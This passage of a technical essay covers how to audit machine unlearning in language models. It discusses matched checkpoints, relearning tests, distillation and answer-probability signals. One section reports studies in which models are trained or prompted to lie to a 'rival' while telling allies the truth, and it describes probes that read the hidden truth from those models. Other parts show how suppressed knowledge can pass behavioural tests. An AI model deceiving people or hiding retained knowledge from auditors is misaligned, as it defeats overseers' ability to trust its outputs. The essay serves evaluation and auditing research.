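A perplexity ratio of 1.2 means about 0.18 nats of extra loss per token. Taking the earliest qualifying checkpoint stops the researcher from picking a flattering one, but it also selects models close to the forgetting limit. Both GPT-2 suppressed references qualified with a forget accuracy of 0.146, and the one successful RMU run qualified at 0.149. If the RMU figure counts all six training phrasings for each of the 48 forget people, it means 43 correct answers out of 288, and one more would have exceeded the limit. The band caps forget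 accuracy but does not require it to match that of the never-exposed references, which score 0.06 at most. A model just under the limit therefore still gives the forgotten answer somewhat more often than they do.

| Training | GPT-2 Small | Qwen3-0.6B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressed references | In the band at steps 480 ($k=11$) and 280 ($k=9$) | In the band at steps 100 to 180 |
| NPO | Two seeds in the band; the third forgot only after breaking the perplexity limit | Missed in the first run; all three seeds later met a relaxed limit, and one also met the original |
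| Gradient difference | Missed | Missed under both limits |
| RMU | Missed: forget accuracy never fell below 0.99 before perplexity broke the limit | In the band at step 1,000, after a longer training budget |

In the first run on Qwen3, every method tested fell outside the band. Kaleem then changed the protocol and disclosed the change. He ran RMU for 1,500 steps instead of 600, and reran NPO and gradient difference with the perplexity limit raised to 1.35, or 0.30 nats per token. He marks the NPO models selected this way and reports them separately.

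Declaring the change lets readers take it into account, but the new perplexity cap of 1.35 is not an independent standard. The first run had already shown NPO and gradient difference reaching the forgetting limit at perplexity ratios between 1.23 and 1.4, a range that includes the new cap. The protocol also judged each method by its first seed, so NPO's exclusion depended partly on the order of the seeds. One NPO seed reached the forgetting limit at a ratio of only 1.06, well within the original cap, and if it had been run first, NPO would probably have qualified without the change.

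### What to match on

Once a researcher matches checkpoints on a measure, that measure can no longer show a difference between them. Kaleem matches on accuracy but not on the probability of the true answer, which is why he could find that his unlearned models differed from the never-exposed one on that probability. Matching on more measures would make the models more alike but leave fewer measures to test them with.

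Accuracy is a loose criterion for matching, because two models with equal accuracy can be wrong in different ways. A model that answers "Lisbon" to every question gets four of the 48 forget people right, the score expected from blind guessing. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) describes a similar case in experiments where a prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Two models each gave every rival the same answer, whatever the bit was. Because the bit varied, their answers were false on 46.5 and 53.5 per cent of trials, which looks like half-learned deception until the trials are split by the true bit. Splitting forget accuracy by city would likewise reveal the model that always answers "Lisbon".

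Lin and colleagues take this down to single questions. They count answers that went from right to wrong ($F$), from wrong to right ($G$), and from one wrong answer to another ($W$). Over $n$ questions, accuracy changes by

$$\Delta\text{Accuracy} = \frac{G - F}{n},$$

which is zero whenever $F$ and $G$ are equal, however large they are, and which ignores $W$ altogether. In eight comparisons matched on programming score, their method and its rivals had nearly the same number of changes between right and wrong, 248 against 251, but 96 against 123 changes from one wrong answer to another. After unlearning, nearly every answer on the forget set is wrong, so most of the difference between two models would fall in the part that accuracy leaves out.

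Comparing answers person by person would be a stricter criterion, but it can't require full agreement, because two never-exposed models' answers about Ilka Moravent are both guesses and may differ. A sensible standard would be the rate at which never-exposed models with different seeds agree.

Two models can have the same accuracy but different knowledge even when accuracy is an average of probabilities rather than a count of right answers. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) define accuracy as the average probability that a model puts on the correct option. With four options, a model that puts 0.25 on the correct option every time scores 25 per cent. A model that puts 0.97 on the correct option for a quarter of the questions and 0.01 for the rest also scores 25 per cent, but it plainly knows a quarter of the answers.

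Checkpoints that match in one test format may also fail to match in another. On a commonsense test, Lin and colleagues found almost identical accuracy, 85.22 and 85.20 per cent, when they scored the option to which the model gave the highest probability. When the same models had to write the letter of their choice, accuracy was 68.2 and 74.7 per cent, and the lower-scoring models more often failed to produce a valid letter. Format also affects Kaleem's band. He scored GPT-2 against 30 candidate answers and Qwen3 against 12, so random guessing falls further below 0.15 on GPT-2.

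### Pairing checkpoints instead of fixing a band

Xiao and colleagues tested whether a change to the unlearning loss makes forgotten answers harder to bring back by retraining. In their main comparison, on computer-security questions with Llama-3.1-8B, retraining raised accuracy by 17.0 points without the change and by 5.7 points with it. However, the two models started from different forget accuracies of 20.2 and 25.9 per cent.

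They therefore ran both versions up to the same limit on general language loss and saved a checkpoint every epoch. They retrained each checkpoint separately, then compared one from each version whose forget accuracies were almost equal, at 23.6 and 23.9 per cent. Retraining now raised accuracy by 15.3 points without the change and 8.7 points with it. The gap between the rises had shrunk from 11.3 points to 6.6, so the unequal starting points probably accounted for a good part of the original gap. Matching had much less effect on the difference in accuracy after retraining, which was 5.6 points lower with the change in the main comparison and 6.3 points lower in the matched one.

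This design takes more compute than Kaleem's because it runs the retraining test on every checkpoint. It also doesn't control for other differences between the matched checkpoints, such as the amount of unlearning. One had taken 96 training steps and the other 208.

Often several pairs of checkpoints match equally well, and a researcher who chooses among them after seeing the results can choose the pair that gives the preferred answer. Lin and colleagues avoid this with an ordered rule. Each run has five checkpoints, which gives 25 possible pairs for every seed. They take the pair with the smallest gap in programming score and break ties by the smallest gap in validation loss. If pairs are still tied, they prefer the earliest epoch of their own method, then the earliest epoch of the rival, and in some comparisons then use the order of the checkpoints' identifiers. They reject any pair whose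 programming scores differ by more than one percentage point, so the two checkpoints can differ by at most two of the 224 problems solved. None of these criteria uses the answer changes they later counted. The word "earliest" in Kaleem's procedure also prevents researchers from choosing a pair based on the results.

### A difference that disappeared

Matching checkpoints on behaviour can overturn a finding about models' internals. Jayabahu compared two ways of getting a model to deceive a rival. One used reinforcement learning to reward true answers to allies and false answers to rivals. The other skipped that training and told the model in its prompt to deceive rivals. He trained a linear probe to read a secret bit from the model's hidden states on ally trials, then tested it on rival trials.

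On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's AUROC was 0.000 for the reward-trained model, meaning that it ranked the trials exactly backwards, and between 0.985 and 0.998 for the instructed model. Copying hidden states from an ally conversation into a rival conversation flipped the reward-trained model's answer on at least 99 per cent of trials, but the instructed model's on only 50 to 61 per cent. Taken alone, these results suggest that training a model to deceive changes how it represents the truth in a way that an instruction does not.

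But the instructed model was also worse at the game. It answered rivals falsely on only 73.5 per cent of trials and allies truthfully on 90.2 per cent. Jayabahu then looked at eight pairs in which both models played perfectly. The probe scored 0.000 on both models in every pair, and in the pairs he put through the copying test, copying flipped at least 95 per cent of answers by either route. Of the six measures he compared, only a probe that read the hidden state three tokens before the answer still showed a consistent difference. That difference was in the opposite direction, with the reward-trained model's readings less inverted by an average of 0.12 (95 per cent interval 0.04 to 0.20).

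Jayabahu calls this a failure to reproduce the difference, "not demonstrated equivalence". This caution is justified because two of the measures could not have distinguished the models. An AUROC of 0.000 is also the lowest possible score, so two models with that score may still differ in ways the probe can't detect. To claim equivalence, a researcher would have to choose a margin beforehand, say 0.05, and show that the whole interval for the difference lies inside it.

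The matched pairs also all come from Gemma and Qwen models. The original difference appeared in Llama-3.1-8B, which has no matched pair, so a peculiarity of Llama could explain it just as well as the mismatch in behaviour does. I would still not rely on that difference, because the comparison that produced it already had two possible explanations.

Matching checkpoints on behaviour isn't enough to make probe readings comparable. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B two prompts that led it to deceive rivals on 80.3 and 80.5 per cent of trials. Probes trained separately for each prompt scored 0.998 and 0.080. Across all pairs of prompts with similar deception rates, the median gap in scores was 0.335 for freshly trained probes and 0.025 for a single fixed probe, so most of the spread came from retraining the probe.

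### The runs that never qualify

Excluding failed runs keeps the comparison fair among those that remain, but the remaining runs are not a random sample. Kaleem's GPT-2 results for unlearning methods all rest on two NPO seeds, and his RMU results on Qwen3 come from one seed. He has no internal measurements for gradient difference inside the band on either model. His conclusions therefore concern runs that forgot the target knowledge with little loss of other abilities.

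The perplexity limit could bias the readings if blocking a fact near the output does less damage to the model than removing it. The suppressed references make that plausible. Only their top layers could change, and they entered the band with little rise in perplexity, which was mostly harder to achieve with methods that could change more of the network. A run that removed the fact might do more damage along the way, exceed the limit and never be tested. There is no direct evidence that this happened, and probes recover far less information about the city from the surviving NPO models than from the suppressed references, which counts against the simplest version of this concern. The limit could still favour runs that hide the fact over runs that remove it.

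Kaleem recommends reporting whether each method entered the band, and his released logs include the excluded runs. It would also help to run the internal tests on those runs at the checkpoints where they came closest to the band, and to label the results clearly. If the results resembled those from the included runs, the selection would matter little.

The same problem arises whenever a comparison requires models with matching scores. Lin and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B on programming, but these models' scores fell slightly on average, so they can't be included in the comparison at matched scores. The advantage that Lin and colleagues report therefore applies to models that learned the task.

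### Scoring the checkpoints that remain

Each diagnostic gives one score per forget person, such as the log-probability of her true city. Write $d_i(M)$ for person $i$'s score in model $M$, and $A$ for the never-exposed model. With $n = 48$ people,

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_d(M) = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(\mathbf{1}[d_i(M) > d_j(A)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[d_i(M) = d_j(A)]\right)$$

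where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Take three people with scores of −2, −6 and −9 in $M$ and −5, −8 and −10 in $A$. The first beats all three of the never-exposed scores, the second beats two and the third beats one, so the AUROC is 6/9, or 0.67. A value well below 0.5 is informative too, since it means that $M$ scores lower than a model that never met the facts.

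When each person counts simply as right or wrong, most comparisons are ties and the formula reduces to

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(a_M - a_A)$$

with $a_M$ and $a_A$ for the two accuracies. An unlearned model at 0.146 and a never-exposed one at 0.04 give 0.55, which is what Kaleem reports for both suppressed references on GPT-2. The band therefore goes a long way towards guaranteeing that accuracy on the training phrasings can't separate the models. Accuracy on new phrasings is the fairer behavioural test, because the band places no limit on it.

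An AUROC counts as a difference only if it lies outside the noise floor. Kaleem also computes bootstrap intervals by repeatedly resampling the 48 people with replacement and recalculating the AUROC. These intervals reflect variation from the choice of people but not from training. Only the extra never-exposed seeds can show how much training varies, and there are just two of them.

The control people allow a correction for general damage. With bars for averages, and $F$ and $C$ for the forget and control people, the forget-specific effect is

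$$\left[\bar d_F(M) - \bar d_F(A)\right] - \left[\bar d_C(M) - \bar d_C(A)\right].$$

Suppose the never-exposed model gives the true city an average log-probability of −9 nats in both groups, and an unlearned model gives it −20 for the forget people and −13 for the control people. The drop is 11 nats for the forget people and 4 for the control people, about whom there was nothing to forget. Subtracting the 4 nats as general damage leaves 7. For one of the NPO models on GPT-2, general damage made up about two thirds of the drop. This correction may be somewhat too strict, because the control people have the same kind of invented names and appear in the same kind of sentence. If the unlearning spreads to them because of that resemblance, the formula counts the spread as damage.

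AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so Kaleem also reports how far a model lies between two references:

$$\mathrm{pos}_d(M) = \frac{\bar d(M) - \bar d(A)}{\bar d(R) - \bar d(A)}.$$

Here $R$ is a reference model that has the facts, usually the present model. The never-exposed model has position 0 and $R$ has position 1. If a probe's accuracy is 0.10 on the never-exposed model, 0.90 on the present model and 0.18 on an unlearned model, the unlearned model's position is (0.18 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10) = 0.10.

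The scale becomes unstable when the two references are close together. Suppose retraining raises accuracy by 0.04 in the never-exposed model, 0.06 in the reference and 0.10 in an unlearned model. The unlearned model's position is then 3, but it would be 6 if the reference had gained 0.05. Kaleem warns of this instability for relearning, where some of his positions exceed 3. Such a value shouldn't be read as three times as much knowledge.

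### Two bugs that nobody noticed

Matching checkpoints in behaviour depends on measuring that behaviour correctly, which an earlier, unpublished version of Kaleem's study failed to do. To process several prompts at once, the software padded the shorter ones on the left to make them all the same length. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position in the text, and the software counted the padding as text, so the model processed padded prompts at the wrong positions without producing an error message. For one forget prompt, the correct city had a log-probability of −3.94 (2 per cent) in a padded batch and −0.0012 (99.9 per cent) when the prompt ran alone.

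The present model's measured retain and forget accuracies were 0.33 and 0.38 before the fix, and both were 1.0 after it. The error had changed every behavioural figure in that version, and so changed the band too. Because the retain limit is 0.8 times the present model's accuracy, a model needed to score only about 0.26 on the retained facts to pass. The measured forget accuracy was already most of the way down to the limit before unlearning began. Kaleem selected all the checkpoints again.

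The other bug was in the code that extracted the hidden states. It put a start-of-text token before each prompt, although the models had never seen that token in training or when answering the test questions. The behavioural scores and the internal readings therefore came from different inputs, and a mismatch between them could have looked like evidence that the model held a fact it did not state.

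Running a few prompts both alone and in a batch would have caught the padding error. Checking the present reference's score would also have caught it, because a model just trained until it knows every forget fact should not score 0.38 on those facts.

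## Why equal behaviour does not establish equal internal states

Two checkpoints can agree on every measure in a matching band and still differ inside, because many settings of a model's weights produce the same answers. Kaleem's GPT-2 has 124 million weights, and his test of the forget facts in their training phrasings has 288 prompts, six for each of 48 people. Scoring each answer right or wrong rules out some settings of the weights but leaves a vast range of others. Recording the model's complete next-token probabilities on those prompts would rule out more, but would still not identify a single setting. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so those probabilities amount to about 14.5 million numbers. A system of 14.5 million equations with 124 million unknowns generally has many solutions, which can differ in anything the equations don't constrain.

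Testing a model on more inputs rules out more of the weight settings that could have produced its behaviour, but even its outputs on every possible input would not identify a single setting. For example, swapping two neurons in the same MLP layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the list of weights but not the function. This swap has no consequences, because both versions also respond alike to further training. Other differences in the weights also leave the outputs unchanged but strongly affect how the model changes when it is trained again.

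### An example with two weights

Take a model that multiplies its input $x$ by a weight $a$ to get a hidden value, and multiplies that value by a second weight $w$ to get its output:

$$y = w\,a\,x.$$

We want the output $y$ to be 1 when $x = 1$, and the loss is half the squared error, $L = \tfrac{1}{2}(y-1)^2$. Model A has $a = 1$, model B has $a = 0.1$, and both have $w = 0$. Both models therefore output 0 for every $x$, so no test of their outputs can distinguish them.

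Now we train each model for one step. At $x = 1$ the gradients are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = (y-1)\,a, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = (y-1)\,w.$$

Since $y$ and $w$ are both 0, the first gradient is $-a$ and the second is 0. A step of size 0.5 raises $w$ to $0.5a$ and leaves $a$ unchanged. Model A now has $w = 0.5$ and outputs 0.5. Model B has $w = 0.05$ and outputs 0.005, a hundredth as much. If we keep training, model B's output first exceeds 0.5 on the seventh step.

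More generally, a small step of size $\eta$ changes the output by about

$$\Delta y \approx \eta\,(1-y)\,(a^2 + w^2).$$

The output depends on the product of the two weights, while the speed of learning depends on the sum of their squares. Infinitely many pairs of weights have the same product but different sums of squares, so the output does not determine the speed of learning.

Model A resembles an unlearned model that has lost only the last step in getting from Ilka Moravent's name to Lisbon, whereas model B has to learn all the steps. However, training on something else that uses the same input could also have produced model A's large first weight. Model A would learn just as quickly in that case, so its speed does not show that it had learned this particular fact before.

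### Models that hide a fact and pass the behavioural test

The argument applies to Kaleem's suppressed references, which are real language models. They withhold the birth cities, but their frozen lower layers are identical to those of a model that states the cities. Kaleem scored each person in the forget set by whether the model ranked their true city first, then compared these scores with those of a model that was never exposed to the cities.

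On Qwen3, the suppressed references had an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.55 on the training phrasings and 0.51 to 0.53 on new ones. On GPT-2, both had an AUROC of 0.55 on the training phrasings, and 0.56 and 0.58 on new ones. An auditor who read only the answers would conclude that all these models had forgotten the cities.

The GPT-2 result of 0.58 is just above the noise floor, which reaches 0.56. If each person were scored only as right or wrong, 0.58 would correspond to a gap of 16 percentage points in accuracy. With 48 people and only two extra seeds to estimate the noise, this is weak evidence of a difference, and far too weak to identify a model with suppressed knowledge.

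A sceptic could reply that accuracy is a coarse measure, and that a model matching a never-exposed model's whole output distribution would perhaps have to match its internal states too.

### Copying a never-exposed model

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, under far better conditions than a developer normally has. They trained one model that was never exposed to the unwanted knowledge, then trained a second model, which already had that knowledge, to copy the first model's outputs directly.

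They did this for two skills, using scaled-down versions of Google's Gemma 2 architecture with 14 layers. In the language setting, the skill to forget was Korean. The present reference had 100 million parameters and trained on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, while the never-exposed model trained only on the English. In the arithmetic setting, the models had 300 million parameters. The skills to forget were multiplication and division, presented as equations and short word problems, and the skills to keep were addition and subtraction. The present reference trained for 1,000 steps on all four operations mixed with English web text, and solved about 87 per cent of the problems in both groups. The never-exposed model trained on additional English text instead of multiplication and division.

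The copying used *distillation*, in which one model, the student, learns to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. The loss was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{v} p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)},$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary, $p$ is the teacher's distribution for the next token and $q$ the student's. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The never-exposed model was the teacher, and the training text covered both what the student should keep and what it should lose. The student therefore learned how a model that has never studied Korean responds to Korean text, which is exactly the target that practical unlearning methods lack.

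Lee and colleagues trained two students in this way, one starting from the present reference's weights and the other from random weights. In both settings, the divergence from the teacher fell towards zero.

They then trained both students and the teacher on the forget material for 500 steps. The language setting used about 8 million tokens of Korean, less than 1 per cent of what the present reference was originally trained on. The arithmetic setting used about 2 million tokens, with one part multiplication and division to three parts English. They repeated the training at ten learning rates, from one millionth to one thousandth, and tested the models every five steps. At each test they took the best result across the learning rates, so that a badly chosen rate couldn't make a model appear to lack the knowledge.

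The student that started from the present reference relearned Korean much faster than the teacher whose outputs it had copied, and the same was true of multiplication and division. The student that started from random weights relearned at close to the teacher's pace. The student that started from the present reference was faster at every learning rate. Lee and colleagues present these results as learning curves and don't calculate how many times faster one model relearned than another.

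The random-weights student is a control for the effects of distillation. Both students were trained on the same Korean text, copied the same teacher and minimised the same loss. If exposure to the text had been enough to prepare a model for relearning, both would have relearned quickly. Only the student that started from the present reference's weights did, so its advantage must have come from something in those weights that copying did not remove.

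Retained knowledge of Korean may not explain all of the faster student's advantage. That student had also had more training in total, including two billion tokens before distillation began, and a better-trained model might learn any new language more easily. Lee and colleagues retrained the models only on the forgotten skills. Retraining them on Turkish as well, a language neither had been taught, would have shown how much of the advantage was specific to Korean.

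The result also concerns broad skills. A model that has learned Korean has many things to carry over, including vocabulary, grammar and common phrases, and each makes relearning easier. Ilka Moravent's birth city is one arbitrary link between a name and a city. The same mechanism can operate there, but there is less to carry over, so we should expect a smaller gap.

### Damaging the weights by degrees

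If the starting weights explain the fast relearning, then destroying more of them before distillation should slow it down. Lee and colleagues tested this too. They first suppressed the forget skill with an unlearning method that pushes the model's outputs on forget material towards an even spread. They then made a damaged copy of the unlearned model,

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N,$$

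where $N$ is a set of random weights, $\beta$ sets the size of the noise, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the original to destroy. Finally, they repaired the copy by distilling the undamaged unlearned model into it, until it recovered 95 per cent of that model's performance on the skills to keep or had been through the pretraining data once.

Copies that had taken more damage before the repair relearned more slowly. In the language setting, the improvement was visible at $\alpha = 0.2$ and grew roughly linearly with the computation spent on repair. In arithmetic, a useful improvement needed $\alpha$ of at least 0.55. The repaired copies behaved less alike than the teacher and students did in the first experiment, because the stopping rule checked only the retained skills. Still, relearning speed changed gradually as the researchers destroyed more of the inherited weights, while the models kept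 copying the same outputs.

The demonstration is weaker at a more realistic size. With $\alpha = 0.6$, Gemma-2-2B, a public model with two billion parameters, scored only 25 per cent on MMLU after repair. MMLU is a general test with four options per question, so this is no better than guessing. Lee and colleagues had to use a milder setting, $\alpha = 0.25$, which lowered accuracy from 55 to 49 per cent. They attribute the difficulty to repairing the model with only 0.015 per cent as much text as it was pretrained on. The milder setting still made hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security slower to return.

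### Reading what remains from the weights

In a language model, we usually have to infer leftover knowledge from how quickly it returns. In a small enough network, researchers can see it in the weights. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, used two-layer networks that learn a logical formula such as

$$(x_1 \wedge x_2 \wedge x_3 \wedge x_4) \vee (x_5 \wedge x_6 \wedge x_7 \wedge x_8) \vee \dots$$

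Each $x$ is true or false, and the network should answer "yes" if all the variables in at least one bracket are true. Each bracket, or *clause*, represents a fact. After training, some neurons in the first layer have large positive weights on the variables of a particular clause and push the output towards "yes". Others push it towards "no" when scattered variables are true but don't complete a clause. The first-layer weights therefore show which clauses the network has learned.

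Kodama and colleagues removed a clause from a network in three ways. The first was gradient ascent. The second, the task-vector method, strengthened the clause in a copy of the network, recorded how the weights changed, and moved the original weights in the opposite direction. The third trained a student network to copy the original on data without the clause. For each method, they chose settings that stopped the network from recognising the clause at all but preserved its recognition of the other clauses.

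They then compared the weights before and after by cosine distance, which is 0 for weight patterns that point in the same direction and 1 for patterns at right angles. They also counted how many epochs of retraining (passes through the data) the network needed to recognise 80 per cent of the removed clause's examples again, up to a maximum of 60.

| Method | Distance from the original weights (neurons that detect clauses) | Retraining on the removed clause | Retraining on other clauses only |
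|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 7 epochs | 37 epochs; 54 per cent of runs never recovered |
| Task vector | 0.004 | 10 epochs | 14 epochs; 17 per cent never recovered |
| Distillation | 1.013 | 17 epochs | No run recovered |

After gradient ascent, the network never answered "yes" to the removed clause, yet the direction of the weight pattern that encoded the clause had hardly changed, as measured by cosine similarity. This measure ignores the pattern's length, so it would not detect an equal shrinking of every weight, nor would it distinguish the first weights of models A and B. But the pattern still shows which variables belong together, which the network would have to relearn if the clause were really gone.

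Retraining on the other clauses gives the most striking evidence. In the runs in the table, the clauses shared no variables, so examples of one clause do not show which variables are in another. If retraining on these examples restores the removed clause, the information about it must already have been in the weights.

A simpler possible explanation is that retraining made the networks more likely to answer "yes" to everything. The 80 per cent criterion counts correct detections but not false alarms. The distilled students make this explanation less likely, because the same kind of retraining never brought them up to the criterion.

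The direction in which the weights moved during retraining is also some evidence against it. Kodama and colleagues measured the share of this movement that lay along the line on which unlearning had moved the weights. For the task-vector method, the average share was between 0.91 and 1.00, depending on the data and the type of neuron. A movement in a random direction would average about 0.42 for a clause with four variables. The share was almost as high for clauses that nobody had tried to remove, so retraining seems to have reversed the whole edit, restoring the removed clause along with the rest.

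Researchers can't yet inspect a transformer's weights in this way, and a formula has no equivalent of the many contexts in which a language model is exposed to a real fact. The networks do show, more narrowly, that information can remain in the weights in human-readable form without any sign of it in the output.

### Behaviour changes first

The mismatch between behaviour and internal states may also depend on training time. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) tracked both over very long fine-tuning runs, using an artificial grammar whose structure they knew completely.

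A sequence in this grammar starts as a single symbol, which expands into a pair of symbols. Each of those expands into another pair, and so on through four levels, until there are sixteen tokens. Every symbol has several interchangeable expansions, like synonyms. No two symbols share an expansion, so each sequence has only one derivation. In one set of runs, Luo and colleagues pretrained transformers on the full grammar with six expansions per symbol, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only three of the six. The fine-tuning loss had no term that penalised the other three, which were just absent from the data.

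They measured behaviour by how often the model still used the deleted expansions. They had it generate sequences, parsed each one with the original grammar, and calculated the share of symbols at each level that had been expanded by a deleted rule. Before fine-tuning, this share was about one half.

Their measure of representation was whether the model still treated a deleted expansion as a synonym of a kept one. They took a sequence $x$ written with kept rules and made a copy $x'$, in which one symbol expanded by a deleted rule and everything else stayed the same. They then compared the hidden states near the end of the two sequences:

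$$q = \frac{1}{d}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\hat h(x)\cdot \hat h(x')\right].$$

Here $\hat h$ is the hidden state after the final normalisation, with each of its $d$ coordinates put on a standard scale. A value of $q$ near 1 means the swap makes almost no difference. For comparison, Luo and colleagues also replaced the symbol itself with a different one, which shows how low $q$ falls when the meaning changes.

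The share of deleted expansions in the model's own sequences soon fell to nearly zero, starting with the rules closest to the tokens. But $q$ stayed close to 1 and began to fall only after orders of magnitude more training. Another test showed that the model could still interpret the deleted expansions it had nearly stopped producing. When the context contained them but the correct next token followed the kept rules, the model's predictions stayed close to the best possible until about the time that $q$ fell.

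The two changes also depended differently on the learning rate $\eta$. The time to suppress the behaviour grew in proportion to $1/\eta$, and the time to lose the representation in proportion to $1/\eta^2$. Luo and colleagues explain this by the kind of movement involved. Their optimiser, Adam, takes steps of roughly size $\eta$. When the steps all point the same way, $N$ of them cover a distance of about $\eta N$, so the number needed to go a distance $r$ is

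$$N \approx \frac{r}{\eta}.$$

When the steps are mostly noise and point in random directions, $N$ of them cover only about $\eta\sqrt{N}$, and the number needed is

$$N \approx \left(\frac{r}{\eta}\right)^2.$$

Fine-tuning applies steady pressure against producing the deleted rules but not against understanding them, so the model loses these two abilities through different processes. At a tenth of the learning rate, suppression takes ten times as many steps, and losing the representation takes a hundred times as many. A lower learning rate therefore lengthens the period in which the outputs have changed but the representations have not. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, made the model lose the representation sooner, while a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights delayed or prevented the loss.

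Luo and colleagues also pretrained a transformer on text in two natural languages and fine-tuned it on one of them. Again, its behaviour changed well before its representations did.

In these experiments, models keep the ability to interpret something when the prompt contains it, which requires less than recalling Ilka Moravent's birth city from her name alone. Unlearning also differs from leaving material out of the training data, because its loss acts directly on the forget set, and RMU's acts on the hidden states. The exact scaling may not carry over to unlearning, but if the general pattern does, it affects how we should interpret matched checkpoints. Kaleem's rule of keeping the earliest checkpoint inside the band selects the model when its behaviour has only just changed and random drift has had the least time to act on its hidden states.

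### Different inside, with nothing hidden

Internal states can also differ between models that have the same knowledge, so a difference does not prove that an unlearned model has kept the forgotten facts. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, produced such differences by changing only the order of training. The experiment used pairs of small image networks that recognise handwritten digits, and both networks in a pair started from identical weights. One learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned them in the opposite order. Both then trained on the same images of all ten digits, in the same sequence.

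Mutlu counted a pair as matched at the first checkpoint where both networks had at least 97 per cent accuracy and their accuracies differed by no more than 0.2 percentage points. Within 10,000 updates, 16 of 20 pairs matched. He then compared the networks' hidden states at two layers using centred kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity measure that ignores rotations and changes of overall scale. His history score is one minus the average CKA of the two layers, so it is 0 when the two networks agree perfectly at both layers. The matched pairs averaged 0.139, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.127 to 0.153. The difference persisted in a separate run with five pairs, where the score was 0.190 after 50,000 shared updates.

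Although the networks in a pair had similar accuracies, they gave different answers to 3.06 per cent of images at the matched checkpoints. After 10,000 updates, across all 20 pairs, the networks made errors on an average of 1.40 and 1.52 per cent of the test images, so they could have disagreed on at most 2.92 per cent. They disagreed on 2.74 per cent, so if Mutlu measured disagreement on the same images, they shared hardly any errors. His result is therefore weaker evidence than Lee and colleagues' that the same behaviour can go with different internals, because his networks behaved the same only on average.

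Mutlu's experiment is better evidence that networks can differ internally and still have the same knowledge. He froze the networks after 10,000 updates and trained new linear classifiers to read the digit from their hidden states. With 500 labelled examples per digit, the classifiers' accuracies differed by an average of 0.09 percentage points, well inside the half-point margin he had set for treating them as equivalent. With only 50 examples per digit, the gap was 0.58 points, so the information may have been a little easier to extract from one network than from the other. Neither network had suppressed knowledge of a digit that the other had never learned.

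Distances between weights are even less reliable on their own. In Kodama and colleagues' experiment, the distilled students' weights were at right angles to the original's, although the students still recognised the clauses they were meant to keep. A new network can use its fortieth neuron to detect a clause that the old network detected with its third, and a neuron-by-neuron comparison will then show no resemblance. The large distance is therefore poor evidence that the removed clause was gone, and the failure of retraining to bring it back is much better evidence.

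The same caution applies to comparing an unlearned language model with a never-exposed one. They differ in random seed, number of training steps and data order, as well as in whether they ever met the forget facts. Suppose their hidden states have a history score of 0.15. If two never-exposed models with different seeds also score 0.15 against each other, the seed alone could explain the score. If those two score only 0.05, something other than the seed has contributed, but it could be the unlearned model's extra training. Even if the amount of training were matched, the score would measure only a general difference between the models. Showing that the difference involved Ilka Moravent's birth city would require a test tied to her and Lisbon.

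## What answer probabilities show when the answers match

One test needs no access to hidden states. An auditor asks the model for Ilka Moravent's birth city and records the probability it gives to "Lisbon", the true answer, whatever city it answers with. A never-exposed model has had no training that would make Lisbon less likely for her than Paris or Oslo. Its guesses are usually wrong, but over many people it should give the true city about the same average probability as each of the other eleven. An unlearned model has been trained against the true city, which can lead to *over-suppression*, where the model gives the forgotten answer less probability than a never-exposed model does.

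### From nats to probabilities

A log-probability of $L$ nats is a probability of $e^{L}$. Kaleem reports these averages for the true cities of the forget people on GPT-2:

| Model | Average log-probability | As a probability |
|---|---|---|
| Never-exposed | −9 | 1 in 8,100 |
| Suppressed reference, $k=9$ | −28 | 1 in 1.4 trillion |
| NPO, first seed | −33 | 1 in 210 trillion |
| NPO, second seed | −36 | 1 in 4,300 trillion |
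| Suppressed reference, $k=11$ | −46 | 1 in 10²⁰ |

The first NPO model assigns the true city a log-probability 24 nats below the never-exposed model's, making it about 26 billion times less likely. Even a uniform distribution over GPT-2's whole vocabulary would give each token −10.8 nats.

The never-exposed model's figure is below −2.5, the figure for an even guess among twelve cities. This is probably because the model learned the retain people's cities with near certainty and is just as confident when it guesses about people it never saw in training, so each wrong guess leaves very little probability for the true city. An auditor who used −2.5 as the standard for ignorance would therefore wrongly conclude that the never-exposed model was over-suppressed, so the standard has to come from a trained model.

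On Qwen3, the never-exposed model's answer log-probability averages −11.4 nats, and the suppressed references average about −70. The NPO models, which qualified under the relaxed perplexity limit, are 23 to 46 nats below the never-exposed model, and the RMU model is 8 nats below it. Every suppressed or unlearned model on either architecture has an AUROC between 0.10 and 0.17 against the never-exposed model, well outside the noise floor for both architectures.

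Kaleem calls this the one signal that flagged every unlearned model. But he also made the suppressed references with NPO, so the comparison includes only one other method, RMU. *FaLW* (2026) provides some evidence for a third method, reporting that SalUn gives forgotten data consistently lower probabilities than a retrained model does. *Learn to Unlearn for Deep Neural Networks* (2023) had already warned of a "Streisand Effect", in which unusually low confidence on the deleted data reveals the deletion.

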